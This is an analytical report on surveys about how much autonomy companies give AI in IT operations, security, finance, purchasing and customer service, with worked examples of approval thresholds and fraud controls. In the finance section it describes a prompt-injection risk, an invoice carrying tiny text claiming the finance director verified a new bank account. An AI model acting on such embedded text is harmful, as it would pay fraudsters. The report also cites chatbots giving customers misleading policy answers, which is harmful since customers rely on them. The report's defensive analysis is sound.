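Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) reports how far IT departments have gone in using AI. Ivanti sells software that can manage and repair company devices without human intervention, so it gains if customers see such automation as normal. Ravn Research ran the survey in February and March 2026 in the US, the UK, France, Germany, Australia and Japan. The respondents included 1,500 IT and cybersecurity professionals at organizations with at least 500 people.

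Adjusting performance settings was the most common action that AI took on its own (52%), followed by isolating risky devices (50%), restarting services (47%) and applying patches (46%), which are software updates that fix faults or security holes. Isolating a device cuts it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach others. All four actions usually affect one machine or service at a time, and someone can often undo them in minutes, though a bad patch can be harder to reverse.

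IT professionals were stricter about serious incidents. 55% would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents, and 52% would never do so when informing executives or other stakeholders about an incident. Executives act on these updates. If AI wrongly reports that no customer data leaked, the company might repeat the claim to customers and a regulator before anyone checks it.

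Respondents had some reason for caution. Of the IT professionals, 68% had personally seen AI produce false output that could have affected operations. That includes 52% whose teams caught the errors before they caused problems and 16% whose teams did not, or about a quarter of those who had seen any. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* treats the 52% as a share of the 68%, but the figures add up only if it is a share of all respondents. These percentages count respondents rather than errors, so someone who saw one mistake in 10,000 actions counts the same as someone who sees mistakes daily.

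Ivanti recommends letting AI restart failed services and apply routine patches, while people validate system-wide configuration changes and emergency incident responses. This is exception review, which requires someone to be responsible for each exception. Although 85% of IT professionals said every AI agent and workflow had a named owner, only 42% said accountability was clear. A named owner may not know they are responsible when an agent shuts down a server.

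### Patching and the system administrators

In a press release about its survey, Ivanti (2026) adds that another 45% of IT professionals plan to automate patch deployment with AI within 24 months. If they all did, nine in ten of these organizations would be using it. System administrators, who keep a company's servers and computers running, have been too optimistic about this kind of forecast before.

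Action1 (2026), which sells patching software, published a survey of more than 1,000 system administrators on 30 July 2026. Only 16% reported using AI to optimize patch management, although 67% had predicted in 2024 that it would be fully automated by 2026. For incident detection and remediation, 19% reported using AI, while 67% had predicted full automation. These figures understate the shortfall in one way, because they count any use of AI, whereas the prediction was of full automation.

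The two surveys may also have reached different people. Action1 (2024) surveyed 450 system administrators among its own customers, and the 2026 release doesn't describe how the company recruited respondents. A change in respondents could explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that over-optimism probably explains most of it.

The administrators were less willing to trust AI with decisions that would directly affect live systems. About half would trust it to assess how serious a patch is (51%) or schedule updates (47%). Only 17% would let it decide on its own when to patch production servers, the machines that customers and staff are using, and 11% would let it override existing patching policies. Restarting a server during business hours can stop sales for the whole company, even if the patch itself is fine.

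According to Kiteworks, 14% of respondents in Action1's full report would let AI deploy patches to production without human oversight, while 53% would require supervision. 40% would never let AI override patching policy. Administrators seem more willing to let AI act within a rule than override it.

In Ivanti's survey, 46% of respondents said their company uses AI to apply patches, nearly three times Action1's 16%. Ivanti surveyed only organizations with at least 500 people, while Action1's software is free for the first 200 devices, which probably attracts small firms. The questions also differed. "Applying patches" could include an old scheduling tool with a new AI feature, and a respondent whose company uses AI to patch laptops could say yes even if a person approves every server patch.

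### Leaders hesitate, and specialists hesitate more

Riverbed, which sells network and application monitoring software, asked about approval more broadly in a survey of 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight*). Of these, 77% said their organization was hesitant to let AI make operational decisions without human approval, and 21% expected full autonomy within a year. Australian respondents were more cautious, with 84% hesitant and 14% expecting full autonomy.

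Reports of the survey result used stronger wording as it spread. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* says the 77% work for organizations that "didn't want to" allow such decisions. The headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) says they "require human approval". The survey supports the mildest wording, that companies are hesitant, because a hesitant company may still let AI do something like restart a printer server.

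Technical specialists, who run these systems, were more doubtful than leaders. Only 36% were highly confident in their organization's AI governance, compared with 42% of all respondents. The 42% includes the specialists, so the gap between them and everyone else is more than six points. ITPro also reports that only 17% of specialists expected fully autonomous agents to make up a large part of their employer's operations in the next few years.

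Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* offers some reasons for this hesitation. Leaders rated their organization's data more highly than the specialists who work with it did. Only 17% of respondents had a unified view of their networks, applications, devices and cloud services, so an agent looking for the cause of an outage might see only part of the problem. And 51% said they lacked enough oversight of how well their agents perform. Specialists may also want to protect their own role, or may expect to be the ones called when an automatic change fails at night.

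In Cisco (2026), 80% of respondents were comfortable with high or full autonomy on production networks, which seems to contradict Riverbed's result. Cisco, which sells network equipment, reported this under the heading "The Autonomy Consensus Already Happened". But a person can be comfortable with "high" autonomy and still want to approve major changes, and an organization may hesitate over something that individuals are comfortable with. The two firms' commercial interests also differ. Riverbed's marketing chief presents the hesitation as a gap that its monitoring products help to close, while Cisco benefits if customers think their rivals have already adopted autonomy.

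### How security teams handle a break-in

Large companies often have a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, on cybersecurity operations, gives the most direct figures on how much these teams let AI do. Only 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in the security operations centre, including by taking some remediation actions. Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it could only make recommendations. Darktrace sells AI that responds to attacks, so a low figure for independent action isn't obviously in its interest, although the figure does suggest that many potential customers still need persuading.

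Darktrace's 14% and Ivanti's 50% for isolating devices can both be accurate, because Darktrace asked for one overall level of autonomy and Ivanti asked about particular actions. A team whose AI isolates infected laptops without approval but asks before doing anything else might well describe its overall approach as using human approval.

Chief information security officers, who head these teams, were slightly more permissive. Of them, 18% reported that AI acts independently, 75% that it acts with approval, and 5% that it only makes recommendations. Riverbed found a difference in the same direction between leaders and specialists.

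Darktrace also reports that 74% of respondents are limiting AI's autonomy in their security operations until its explainability improves. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the same figure, but it also reports that 89% say they have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI's output, which is hard to reconcile with the 74%. Perhaps respondents can follow the reasoning behind an alert but not behind a decision to shut something down. Or perhaps explainability is an easy reason to give when they are really worried about who will be blamed.

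Attitudes look more relaxed when pollsters ask about comfort. CIO Influence's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* covers a separate Ivanti survey of more than 1,200 cybersecurity professionals, in which 77% expressed "some level" of comfort with letting agents act without human review. That phrase could include people who are only slightly comfortable, or comfortable only with minor tasks.

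For its *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), the security software vendor Strike48 asked 100 security chiefs about first-line work, which mostly means sorting alerts and passing on the serious ones. 84% agreed that AI agents should be doing this work, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. With 100 respondents, the usual margin of error on the 22% is about eight points, far too small to explain the gap. Many security chiefs evidently want agents to do this work with a person still involved.

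### The case for acting before anyone approves

The main argument for letting AI contain an attack without human approval is that approval takes time. Suppose an intruder gets into a laptop at three in the morning and can reach another machine every five minutes. AI spots the break-in at once, but the analyst on call takes 30 minutes to wake up, log in and approve isolating the laptop. By then the intruder has reached six more machines. At noon, an analyst already watching the screen might approve it in two minutes, before the intruder reaches another machine. The argument is strongest at night and on days when alerts arrive faster than people can read them.

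Security chiefs feel this pressure. One at an American biopharmaceutical company told Deloitte that a team once had weeks to deal with a new vulnerability, but "these days it's getting down to hours." Another, at a healthcare company, argued that trying to prevent every compromise would make it very hard to do business, so a company should aim to spot each one quickly and contain it immediately. Neither said that AI should act without approval. A team with hours to respond has time for a person to approve an action, so the case for removing approval depends on attacks that spread in minutes.

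The cybersecurity firm Kai surveyed 500 security chiefs for a report on autonomous defence, and 63% thought AI currently gives attackers the advantage, according to SecurityInfoWatch. While 89% said their organizations were prepared for AI-driven attacks, only 28% called them very prepared. Opinions about who is ahead don't measure how fast attacks spread or how much approval delays the response, but they help explain why security chiefs might accept some mistaken shutdowns in exchange for a faster response.

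### How mistakes spread

The harm from a mistaken shutdown depends mostly on what the AI shuts down. If it isolates 60 laptops a month and one in 20 is a false alarm, three employees lose perhaps an hour each. Even at the same error rate, mistakenly isolating the server that takes customers' orders may stop the whole company from selling.

Automated systems also tend to repeat mistakes. If an update to the accounting software looks like an attack, the AI could isolate every laptop that installs it, perhaps 3,000 in ten minutes. An analyst who had to approve each isolation would probably notice the pattern after a dozen. The same can happen with access rights. If someone adds the payroll files to the "accountant" role by mistake, the system will follow the rule and give every accountant access to them.

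A company can guard against this by capping how many devices the AI may isolate without approval, for example at ten an hour. This is an approval threshold counted in devices instead of dollars. However, a real attack on 50 machines would hit the cap when speed matters most. A higher cap for laptops and a cap of zero for shared servers would reduce the problem, but an intruder who reaches a server at night would still gain time while the AI waits for approval.

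Deloitte advises companies to decide in advance which actions need approval, which AI can take alone and which events should trigger a pause or an investigation. For access rights, these rules could usefully treat removing access differently from granting it. Speed is a good reason to let AI suspend an account that an intruder seems to control, since a person can restore it later. It is a much weaker reason to let AI grant new rights, because an employee who waits overnight for access to a folder usually loses little, while an intruder with a new administrator account may have copied the data by morning. Suspensions need exceptions too. For example, someone should probably make a phone call before suspending the finance director's account on the last day of the quarter.

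## Invoices, purchasing and budgets

Finance is on both of Zapier's lists because of invoices and budgets, which also differ in how easily a company can check an agent's work. A company can review 500 invoice decisions and count the mistakes. It can't score a budget decision that way, such as spending $400,000 on a second warehouse instead of four salespeople, because it never sees how the other choice would have turned out.

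FSN's *Agentic AI in Finance* (2026) recommends ordinary automation for repetitive accounting transactions and people for judgements such as how to apply an accounting policy in a new situation. A lot of finance work falls between these two, and the report expects agents to be most useful there, where they can analyse data and sometimes act with human approval.

### One supplier payment, step by step

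Suppose a company orders 200 chairs at $45 each, or $9,000 in total. Before paying, its agent compares the order with the supplier's invoice and the delivery note, which warehouse staff sign when the chairs arrive. Accountants call this a three-way match. The company accepts an invoice up to 1% above the value of the goods it received, a margin called the tolerance, to allow for extras such as a small delivery charge. Any payment above $10,000 needs a person's approval, even if the documents match.

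| Goods received | Invoice | Bank account | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chairs, worth $9,000 | $9,060 | On file | The invoice is $60 over, within the $90 tolerance, so the agent pays |
| 190 chairs, worth $8,550 | $9,000 | On file | The invoice is $450 over, so a person asks about the missing chairs |
| 200 chairs, worth $9,000 | $9,000 | New | The amounts match, but a person checks the new account |
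| 300 chairs from a larger order, worth $13,500 | $13,500 | On file | The amounts match, but a person approves because the total is above $10,000 |

This is exception review, and it saves the most work when nearly all invoices look like the one in the top row. The person who approves the $13,500 payment has little left to check, because the chairs have arrived and the company owes the money. It is better to question a large purchase before the company places the order.

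### How a forged invoice gets paid

A forged invoice can pass any check limited to the document itself, such as verifying the supplier's name, tax number, order number and totals. A fraudster who has read the supplier's emails can copy a genuine invoice and change only the bank account.

The three-way match stops invoices for chairs that nobody ordered, but not a fraudster's invoice for chairs the company did order and receive. To catch that, the company has to compare the account number on the invoice with the one in its supplier records. If they differ, it must hold the payment and have someone phone the supplier on a number the company already had, since the one on the invoice may reach the fraudster.

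The fraudster could also write first to ask the company to update its records, so that the forged invoice matches them. The phone call therefore has to come before any change to the records, and the agent that pays invoices shouldn't be able to edit those records.

AI adds another weakness. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) warns of synthetic records and of prompts that fraudsters write to manipulate a model. COSO, which is sponsored by five US accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal controls. For example, an invoice could contain tiny text saying that the finance director has already verified the new account, and a model that reads the whole page might act on it. Ordinary software that compares two account numbers is safer for this check because nothing else on the page affects its result.

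### When one agent creates and approves a payment

Companies usually divide the work of making a payment among several people. One adds suppliers to the records, another places orders, someone in the warehouse confirms deliveries, and a manager releases the money. Segregation of duties is the rule that nobody may control all of these steps. A clerk who did could invent a supplier, send the company an invoice and pay herself. With the work divided, she would need an accomplice, and her colleagues could also catch honest mistakes.

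An agent that both creates and approves payments seems to break this rule. If it misreads an invoice, it will probably approve the payment based on the same misreading. An intruder who takes over its account or an employee who writes its instructions can do both steps.

However, accounting software has long paid matching invoices automatically. In the chair example, people already made the important decisions when a manager approved the order and a warehouse worker signed for the delivery. The agent only checks that the invoice matches the order and the delivery record.

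This defence works only if the agent can't change the records it compares. An agent that can place orders, confirm deliveries or edit bank details could make those records match a false invoice. A company can reasonably let one agent prepare and release a payment if other people control the records, but a person should approve the payment if the agent controls any of them.

Control over the agent's settings matters just as much, because an employee who raised the tolerance from 1% to 20% for an afternoon could let inflated invoices through without handling any payments. COSO recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. In its example of an agent that reconciles accounts, several people must approve any change to the confidence level at which the agent may act alone, and staff then check a sample of the results.

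Using a second agent as the approver helps less than it seems to. Suppose an agent prepares 5,000 payments a month and gets 50 of them (1%) wrong. A checking agent that catches 90% of mistakes would let five wrong payments through. But if both agents use the same model and the same data, they may misread the same invoices in the same way, and most of the 50 could get through. COSO suggests comparing the output of several models, but specifies that they should be independent.

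### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It applies to companies whose securities trade on US public markets. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in every quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They must also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. They must have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison.

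Every year, management must also assess whether the controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each payment. Companies design their own controls, and most US public companies assess them against COSO's framework. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) explains that COSO's AI paper is separate from the framework and only offers guidance on applying it. A company doesn't have to follow the paper's advice, but its officers still need evidence that the company's controls work before they sign.

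Human approval doesn't automatically provide that evidence. In one of COSO's examples, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output. COSO counts this as relying on the AI, so the company should keep records of the model version, the settings and how staff resolved exceptions. If someone redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample, COSO doesn't count this as relying on the AI, and less documentation may be enough.

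Approving payments also doesn't catch errors that involve no payment. In another of COSO's cases, an accounting team used AI to record expenses before the invoices arrived, based on each supplier's past bills. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI stopped recording the monthly cost, so there was nothing for anyone to approve. Staff found the gap only when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, which delayed the accounts. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to set the amount of review, approval and segregation of duties for each use of AI according to its risk.

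### What finance chiefs would hand over

The most detailed answers by task come from *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2025), which surveyed 60 finance chiefs from 23 to 31 October 2025, all at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. It found that 52% were willing to let autonomous AI suggest changes to payment timing or the company's available cash. Fewer than one in three would let it coordinate the month-end close (finalizing the month's accounts), reconcile accounts between companies in the same group, or move money between budgets. With 60 respondents, the usual margin of error is up to 13 points, so small differences between tasks are not meaningful.

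The 52% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a treasurer who receives a suggestion about when to pay still makes the decision. An earlier PYMNTS article, *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications*, describes finance chiefs as reluctant to give up authority over payment, compliance and core treasury decisions.

Of the 60 finance chiefs, 43% expected agents that reallocate budgets to have a high impact on efficiency within a year, but fewer than a third would hand the task over, so they don't seem to hold back because they think the technology is useless. Some finance chiefs are more confident. In Fortune's *AI in 2026* (2025), Marie Myers, finance chief of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, predicted that the company's agents would automate its quarterly close and forecasting in 2026. Her company sells computers for running AI, so she has a reason to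 sound confident.

Forrester Consulting surveyed 1,279 people who make or influence financial decisions, in 11 markets, in February and March 2026. Airwallex, which sells payment and finance software, paid for the study. On average, respondents said AI supported 63% of their core finance workflows with simple or pre-configured tasks and ran 11% autonomously "with minimal human input". They expected the autonomous share to reach 16% within a year. Forrester found that AI use was among the highest in transaction-heavy work such as paying suppliers, where the steps repeat and the thresholds are clear.

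These results may not apply to typical firms. All the respondents' companies had between 201 and 1,000 employees, yet about 98% had revenue of at least $1 billion. That is at least $1 million per employee, which would be unusual for the retailers and travel firms in the sample, so some respondents may have misreported their company's size.

Forrester's interviews help explain the caution. A finance vice president at a telecommunications company in Singapore said that even small errors create a lot of work later, and are most worrying where auditors will examine the results. The finance chief of a US software company expected AI to speed up reconciliations and the month-end close soon, but expected slower progress in strategic finance, where the work is to find out why something happened and the AI first has to learn how the business operates. At a British travel company, AI agents already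 read emails from business partners, retrieve the relevant documents and reply, while staff do a final check.

A company might also keep people on a task because AI would cost more than it saves, even if it trusted an agent to do the work. In EY's *How CFOs plan to leverage AI for growth and productivity in 2026*, one executive complained of spending $1 million or more on AI to save $100,000.

Another survey shows how much wording can change a result. Maximor, which sells AI for finance departments, surveyed 100 finance chiefs at companies with revenue between $50 million and $500 million. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*, two-thirds called human oversight extremely or very critical for accuracy, and another 30% called it somewhat critical. CFO Dive combined these groups and reported that 97% consider it critical.

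These finance chiefs had some reason to want oversight, since 86% said their teams had encountered wrong or invented data when using AI. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* adds that 49% had seen this only once and 38% several times. Finance chiefs in a study reported by CFOtech UK distrusted agents said to run whole processes because they couldn't see how the agents reached their results, the audit trails were thin, and the agents understood too little about the business. These chiefs wanted agents to do routine work and pass exceptions to a person with the relevant context.

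Estimates of current use vary widely. In Maximor's survey, 79% said agents handle at least a quarter of their finance workload. But Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CFO Agenda 2026* (2026), based on a survey with the New York Stock Exchange, found that only 8% had deployed AI tools or agents at scale, while 74% said key finance activities were still at the planning or pilot stage. The surveys covered different companies, and work that an agent "handles" may include drafts that staff check line by line. Forrester's gap between 63% and 11% supports that explanation.

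In Zapier's September 2026 survey of 513 US managers and executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, 41% reported agents in finance, up from 24% in 2025. This was the largest increase of any department. Steele (2026), who reports the survey in *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*, cautions that it doesn't show what the agents are allowed to do there.

### Negotiating and choosing suppliers

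Purchasing leaders seem more willing to let agents act, at least in surveys paid for by Zycus, which sells purchasing software with built-in agents. Jain (2026), in *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling*, describes a survey of 240 senior purchasing leaders that the research firm Foundry ran in January and February 2026. Of these leaders, 82% were open to agents negotiating purchases for them, and 6% already had agents doing so. Zycus' *Procurement AI Report 2026* (2026) describes the 82% as leaders who "want" this, but someone who is open to an agent negotiating the price of printer paper may not want it to negotiate the company's main shipping contract.

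The same leaders said AI did 11% of purchasing work and expected it to do 35% within two years. They most often named security (50%) and trust in AI's decisions (47%) as barriers, while only 15% named unclear returns. Asked which functions were most ready for agents, 49% chose spending analysis, 44% invoices and 42% supplier risk.

The Hackett Group, a consulting firm, also studied purchasing for Zycus. CPOstrategy's *The CPO's Moment of Truth* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents were likely to let agents autonomously negotiate "tail spend", the many small or irregular purchases outside a company's main supplier categories. Fewer than half were confident that they could monitor and control agents. If the same people answered both questions, at least 36% were likely to let agents negotiate but weren't confident that they could monitor and control them. The article doesn't give the number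 of respondents.

Hackett lists payables and autonomous negotiation among the riskiest areas, while Foundry's respondents put invoices near the top for readiness. Both can be right, because software may match invoices very well, but its mistakes send money out of the company.

BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* (2026) reports more caution in purchasing, though it covers only technology purchases. In its survey of more than 200 technology chiefs, purchasing leaders and specialist buyers, a clear majority of companies kept a human in control. Respondents named trust in autonomous decisions (71%), accountability for agents' actions (53%) and the ability to audit decisions (48%) among the obstacles. BCG concludes that organizations are holding deployment back more than the models are, but it also sells advice on redesigning companies around AI.

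Choosing a supplier requires weighing trade-offs, which makes it more like setting a budget than matching an invoice. If one supplier is 8% cheaper and another delivers a week sooner, the company has to decide whether the faster delivery is worth the higher price. PwC's *How AI agents are transforming procurement* describes a process in which an agent notifies suppliers about a tender, while a person agrees with the department that needs the goods on which trade-offs are acceptable. Romano (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, recommends keeping human approval for supplier awards, contract commitments and significant purchases. He argues that AI can't take responsibility for a poor decision or understand every business context.

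### Finance leaders and technology leaders

None of these surveys reports how finance and technology leaders answered the same question, so any comparison is rough. Both groups seem to agree that AI is better suited to routine payments than to budgets.

Finance leaders appear to expect slower progress than technology leaders do. Forrester's respondents forecast a rise of only five percentage points in autonomous workflows within a year, while Zapier described most of the technology leaders it surveyed as confident that AI would fully manage internal, rules-driven work by 2026. One likely reason is that the finance chief has to certify the accounts and explain errors to the auditors.

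Finance chiefs may be more willing than technology leaders to automate compliance work. In the PYMNTS survey, 58% would use autonomous AI in the future to produce compliance reports and filings, whereas Zapier's technology leaders put legal and compliance approvals on their "never" list. But a finance chief could want AI to write an entire filing and still insist on approving and signing it.

### Is a money threshold a good boundary?

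A money threshold caps the loss from any single mistake and also focuses human review on the larger payments, which make up most of the spending. Suppose a company makes 3,000 payments a month, of which 2,700 are below $1,000 and average $300, and the other 300 average $9,300. With a $1,000 threshold, people review only 10% of the payments but about 78% of the money.

The remaining payments still add up to $810,000 a month. If the agent overpays 1% of them by 50%, the company loses about $4,000, which may be less than it would cost to review them all. Fraud is a bigger problem, because a fraudster can find out the threshold and stay below it. If the company pays small invoices without requiring a purchase order, 40 forged invoices for $950 each would cost it $38,000 in a month, and no one would review them. An employee could also avoid approval by splitting a $9,500 laptop order into ten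 smaller ones.

With a monthly limit of $5,000 for each supplier, only five of a supplier's $950 invoices would get through each month. But a fraudster with eight fake suppliers could still collect the full $38,000, so a person also needs to approve every new supplier, however small its first invoice. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) likewise leaves new suppliers and contract terms to people.

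The company could also hold a random 5% of small payments for review, or about 135 a month. There is about an 87% chance that this sample would include at least one of the 40 forged invoices, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it as a forgery.

Small purchases can also be harder for AI to judge. Romano points out that data on tail spend often contains duplicate suppliers, inconsistent descriptions and one-off purchases, which lead AI to misclassify spending. Hackett's respondents were very willing to let agents negotiate these purchases, presumably because each one is small, but a low price only limits the damage from a mistake and doesn't make mistakes less likely.

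IDC, a market research firm, proposes basing an agent's authority on its record instead. In its example, an agent processed 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days, and staff changed 15 of its decisions, all low-value, leaving 98.8% unchanged. The agent then submits a request to handle routine exceptions alone. Such a record is better evidence than a vendor's demonstration, but it depends on staff having actually checked the other 1,225 decisions.

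As with access grants, a clean record leaves some doubt. When no serious errors occur in n independent cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 1,240 cases that is 0.24%, or about 12 serious errors a year at the same volume. The company might accept that risk if each error could cost at most $1,000, but it shouldn't if each could cost $200,000. A good record therefore works best alongside a money threshold.

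IDC also wants every action an agent takes alone to be reversible. Bank transfers fit that condition poorly, because a company often can't recover the money once a fraudster has moved it on. COSO warns of "threshold creep", where a company gradually lets automation do too much. A finance department runs that risk if it raises its limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and then to $5,000 because nothing has gone wrong, especially if it hasn't checked any of the small payments.

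## Messages to customers

A company can cap refunds at a set amount, but most messages to customers don't involve a sum of money. The harm from a wrong message depends mostly on what the customer does in response and whether a correction can reach them before they act.

### Four kinds of message

Suppose an online furniture shop lets an AI agent write to its customers. The simplest message is a routine status update, such as telling a customer that her sofa will arrive on Thursday. If the sofa is coming on Friday, the shop can't unsend the message, but a second one usually fixes the mistake unless the customer has already taken Thursday off work.

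An answer about policy is riskier because the customer may rely on it when spending money. If the agent tells her she has 60 days to return a sofa when the limit is 30, a correction helps only if it reaches her before the 30 days are up. After that, the shop must either honour the 60 days or dispute the return with her.

A refund or other concession costs a known amount, so the shop can set an approval threshold, as it does for supplier payments. Once it has promised an $80 refund, it can't withdraw it without breaking its word. A wrong refusal is easier to reverse, but if the customer gives up without complaining, nobody will know about the mistake.

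A wrong reply to an angry or vulnerable customer can do harm that a refund can't repair. If a woman writes that her husband has died and gets a cheerful payment reminder, the shop can apologize only after she has read it. The value of the order doesn't indicate how much harm a reply could do, since the reminder might be for a $15 lamp.

Having a person approve every message can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a shop's agent answers 3,000 policy questions a month, a person needs two minutes to check each answer, and 1% are wrong. Checking takes 100 hours, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. If each wrong answer costs the shop $60, the 30 mistakes cost only $1,800. An airline with the same volume and error rate, but whose mistakes cost $650 each, would lose $19,500 and should probably check. It is cheaper to have a person approve one answer to each common question and have the agent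 send it word for word, but if an approved answer is wrong, every customer who asks that question will get the same mistake.

### Why AI is common here despite the low ranking

Customer communications came last on Zapier's first list (25%), yet 60% of the organizations in EY's survey use agents for customer-facing tasks. Companies don't seem to have chosen customer service because they trust AI most there. In October 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service leaders, and 91% reported pressure from senior executives to implement AI. In a separate survey of 1,303 leaders, Gartner (2026) found that service departments had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, the most of ten business functions. Only 24% of service leaders had shown positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

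Much of the apparent conflict disappears when surveys separate the types of message. Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 550 heads of customer service and other decision-makers between November 2025 and March 2026. Among those already using AI, 57% had automated status updates, which are the easiest messages to correct. Tools that help staff find or write an answer, but leave a person to send it, were also common, at 55%. Only 17% ran autonomous service from start to finish, and the study doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all respondents or only of those using AI.

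The study also found that reported use of AI in customer service fell from about 95% to 54% in a year. Roland Berger, a consulting firm, attributes the fall to a narrower idea of what counts as AI, although the two surveys also had different respondents. The share of respondents planning to almost fully automate customer service also fell, from 36% to 17%. Roland Berger sells advice on redesigning service departments, so it has a commercial interest in saying that the technology works but companies aren't ready for it.

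### What AI closes alone

Salesforce, which sells customer service software and AI agents, published the results of a spring 2025 survey of 6,500 service professionals in the seventh edition of *State of Service*. Respondents estimated that AI resolved 30% of cases and expected it to resolve 50% by 2027. Their companies used AI agents most often for frequently asked questions, followed by order inquiries.

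The 2026 AI agents edition of Salesforce's *State of Service*, based on 3,075 service professionals, reports that when companies use AI to resolve cases, it works autonomously 40% of the time. This figure covers only cases that involve AI, so it doesn't show that AI's share of all cases rose from 30% to 40%. If AI takes part in half of a company's cases and finishes 40% of those alone, it closes 20% of all cases on its own.

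Investment is an even weaker indicator of how much autonomy companies give AI. In Intercom's *The 2026 Customer Service Transformation Report* (2026), 82% of senior support leaders said their teams had invested in AI over the previous year, but only 10% of all respondents said AI was fully integrated and working at scale. Intercom sells customer service software and urges companies to give AI more of the difficult work.

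Zapier (2026) found that about 20% of the AI-powered workflows it analysed on its own platform focused on responding to messages. These workflows drafted replies to sales leads, answered common support questions automatically and flagged complex issues for a person.

### When AI should hand over

Roland Berger asked service leaders what role human staff should keep. Of the respondents, 46% saw staff as a last resort for major complaints or escalations, up from 20% a year earlier, and 28% thought complex topics would always need a person. Another 22% thought technology could take over most requests, and 4% thought it could replace staff entirely. Each leader probably chose only one answer, so some of the 46% may also think complex topics need a person.

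The usual reason for keeping people involved is that some conversations are complicated or emotional, a view that destinationCRM's *Almost All Customer Service Leaders Under Pressure to Implement AI This Year* attributes to Gartner. Salesforce's 2025 survey gives it some support. Only 35% of respondents with AI rated it excellent at understanding emotions, the lowest share for any of seven tasks.

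Exception review is hard to apply to customer messages, because software has to recognize an upset customer before it can pass her to a person. Sentiment analysis, which tries to detect a customer's mood from her words or voice, was the use of AI that companies in Roland Berger's study had most often stopped in the past year (24%). The firm suggests that the reasons include poor data and inconsistent results across languages and cultures. Simpler rules may work better, such as sending staff every message that mentions a death, a hospital or a fraud, and any customer's second complaint within a week. These would miss some distressed customers, but staff could easily check whether the software was following the rules.

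Gartner's Eric Keller advises letting AI attempt a solution only when its confidence is high. This helps with policy questions, but a high-confidence answer about the refund rule can be correct and still go to a customer who needed a phone call.

IDC would reduce human review in customer service once AI resolves a larger share of cases than people do and escalates the right ones. A company can appear to meet the first condition without solving customers' problems. Elliott Advocacy's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes how Amy Pollick contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account. The chatbot offered to connect her to a person, she typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. This happened four times. If a company counts every conversation that ends without a transfer as resolved, a loop like this raises its resolution rate. A fairer measure would also count customers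 who come back about the same problem within a week or two.

### What customers ask for

In February and March 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers. Half said generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% said the option of reaching a person was essential. Customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

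Customers' preferences also vary with the kind of message. In a survey of 503 North American consumers by the research firm Metrigy, about half found AI very useful for shipping confirmations (49.6%) and for directing them to the right person (50.4%), but 77.5% wanted a person for billing questions. Metrigy contrasts this with another of its surveys, in which 53.6% of IT leaders believed AI handled billing questions better than people did. The IT leaders judged performance and the consumers stated a preference, so the two groups answered different questions, although Metrigy says the question was the same. Even if assured that AI would resolve their issue perfectly, 80.1% of the consumers would still prefer a person, so better performance alone may not change their minds.

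Service staff seem to overestimate how much customers trust AI. In Salesforce's 2026 survey, 65% of service staff said their customers fully trusted it, but the same report cites Metrigy's finding that fewer than 44% of consumers trust AI to handle their customer service needs. Salesforce also found that 77% of companies with customer-facing AI let customers ask for a person at any point. The other 23% may not offer this option, which most customers surveyed by Gartner call essential.

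Human approval means a person reviews the AI's message before it goes out. When customers can only ask for a person afterward, they have to notice the error themselves. They will notice if an order doesn't arrive, but they have no reason to question a plausible answer about policy.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early decision on who is responsible for such a message. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel.

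Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, both at full price, then applied for the reduction. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

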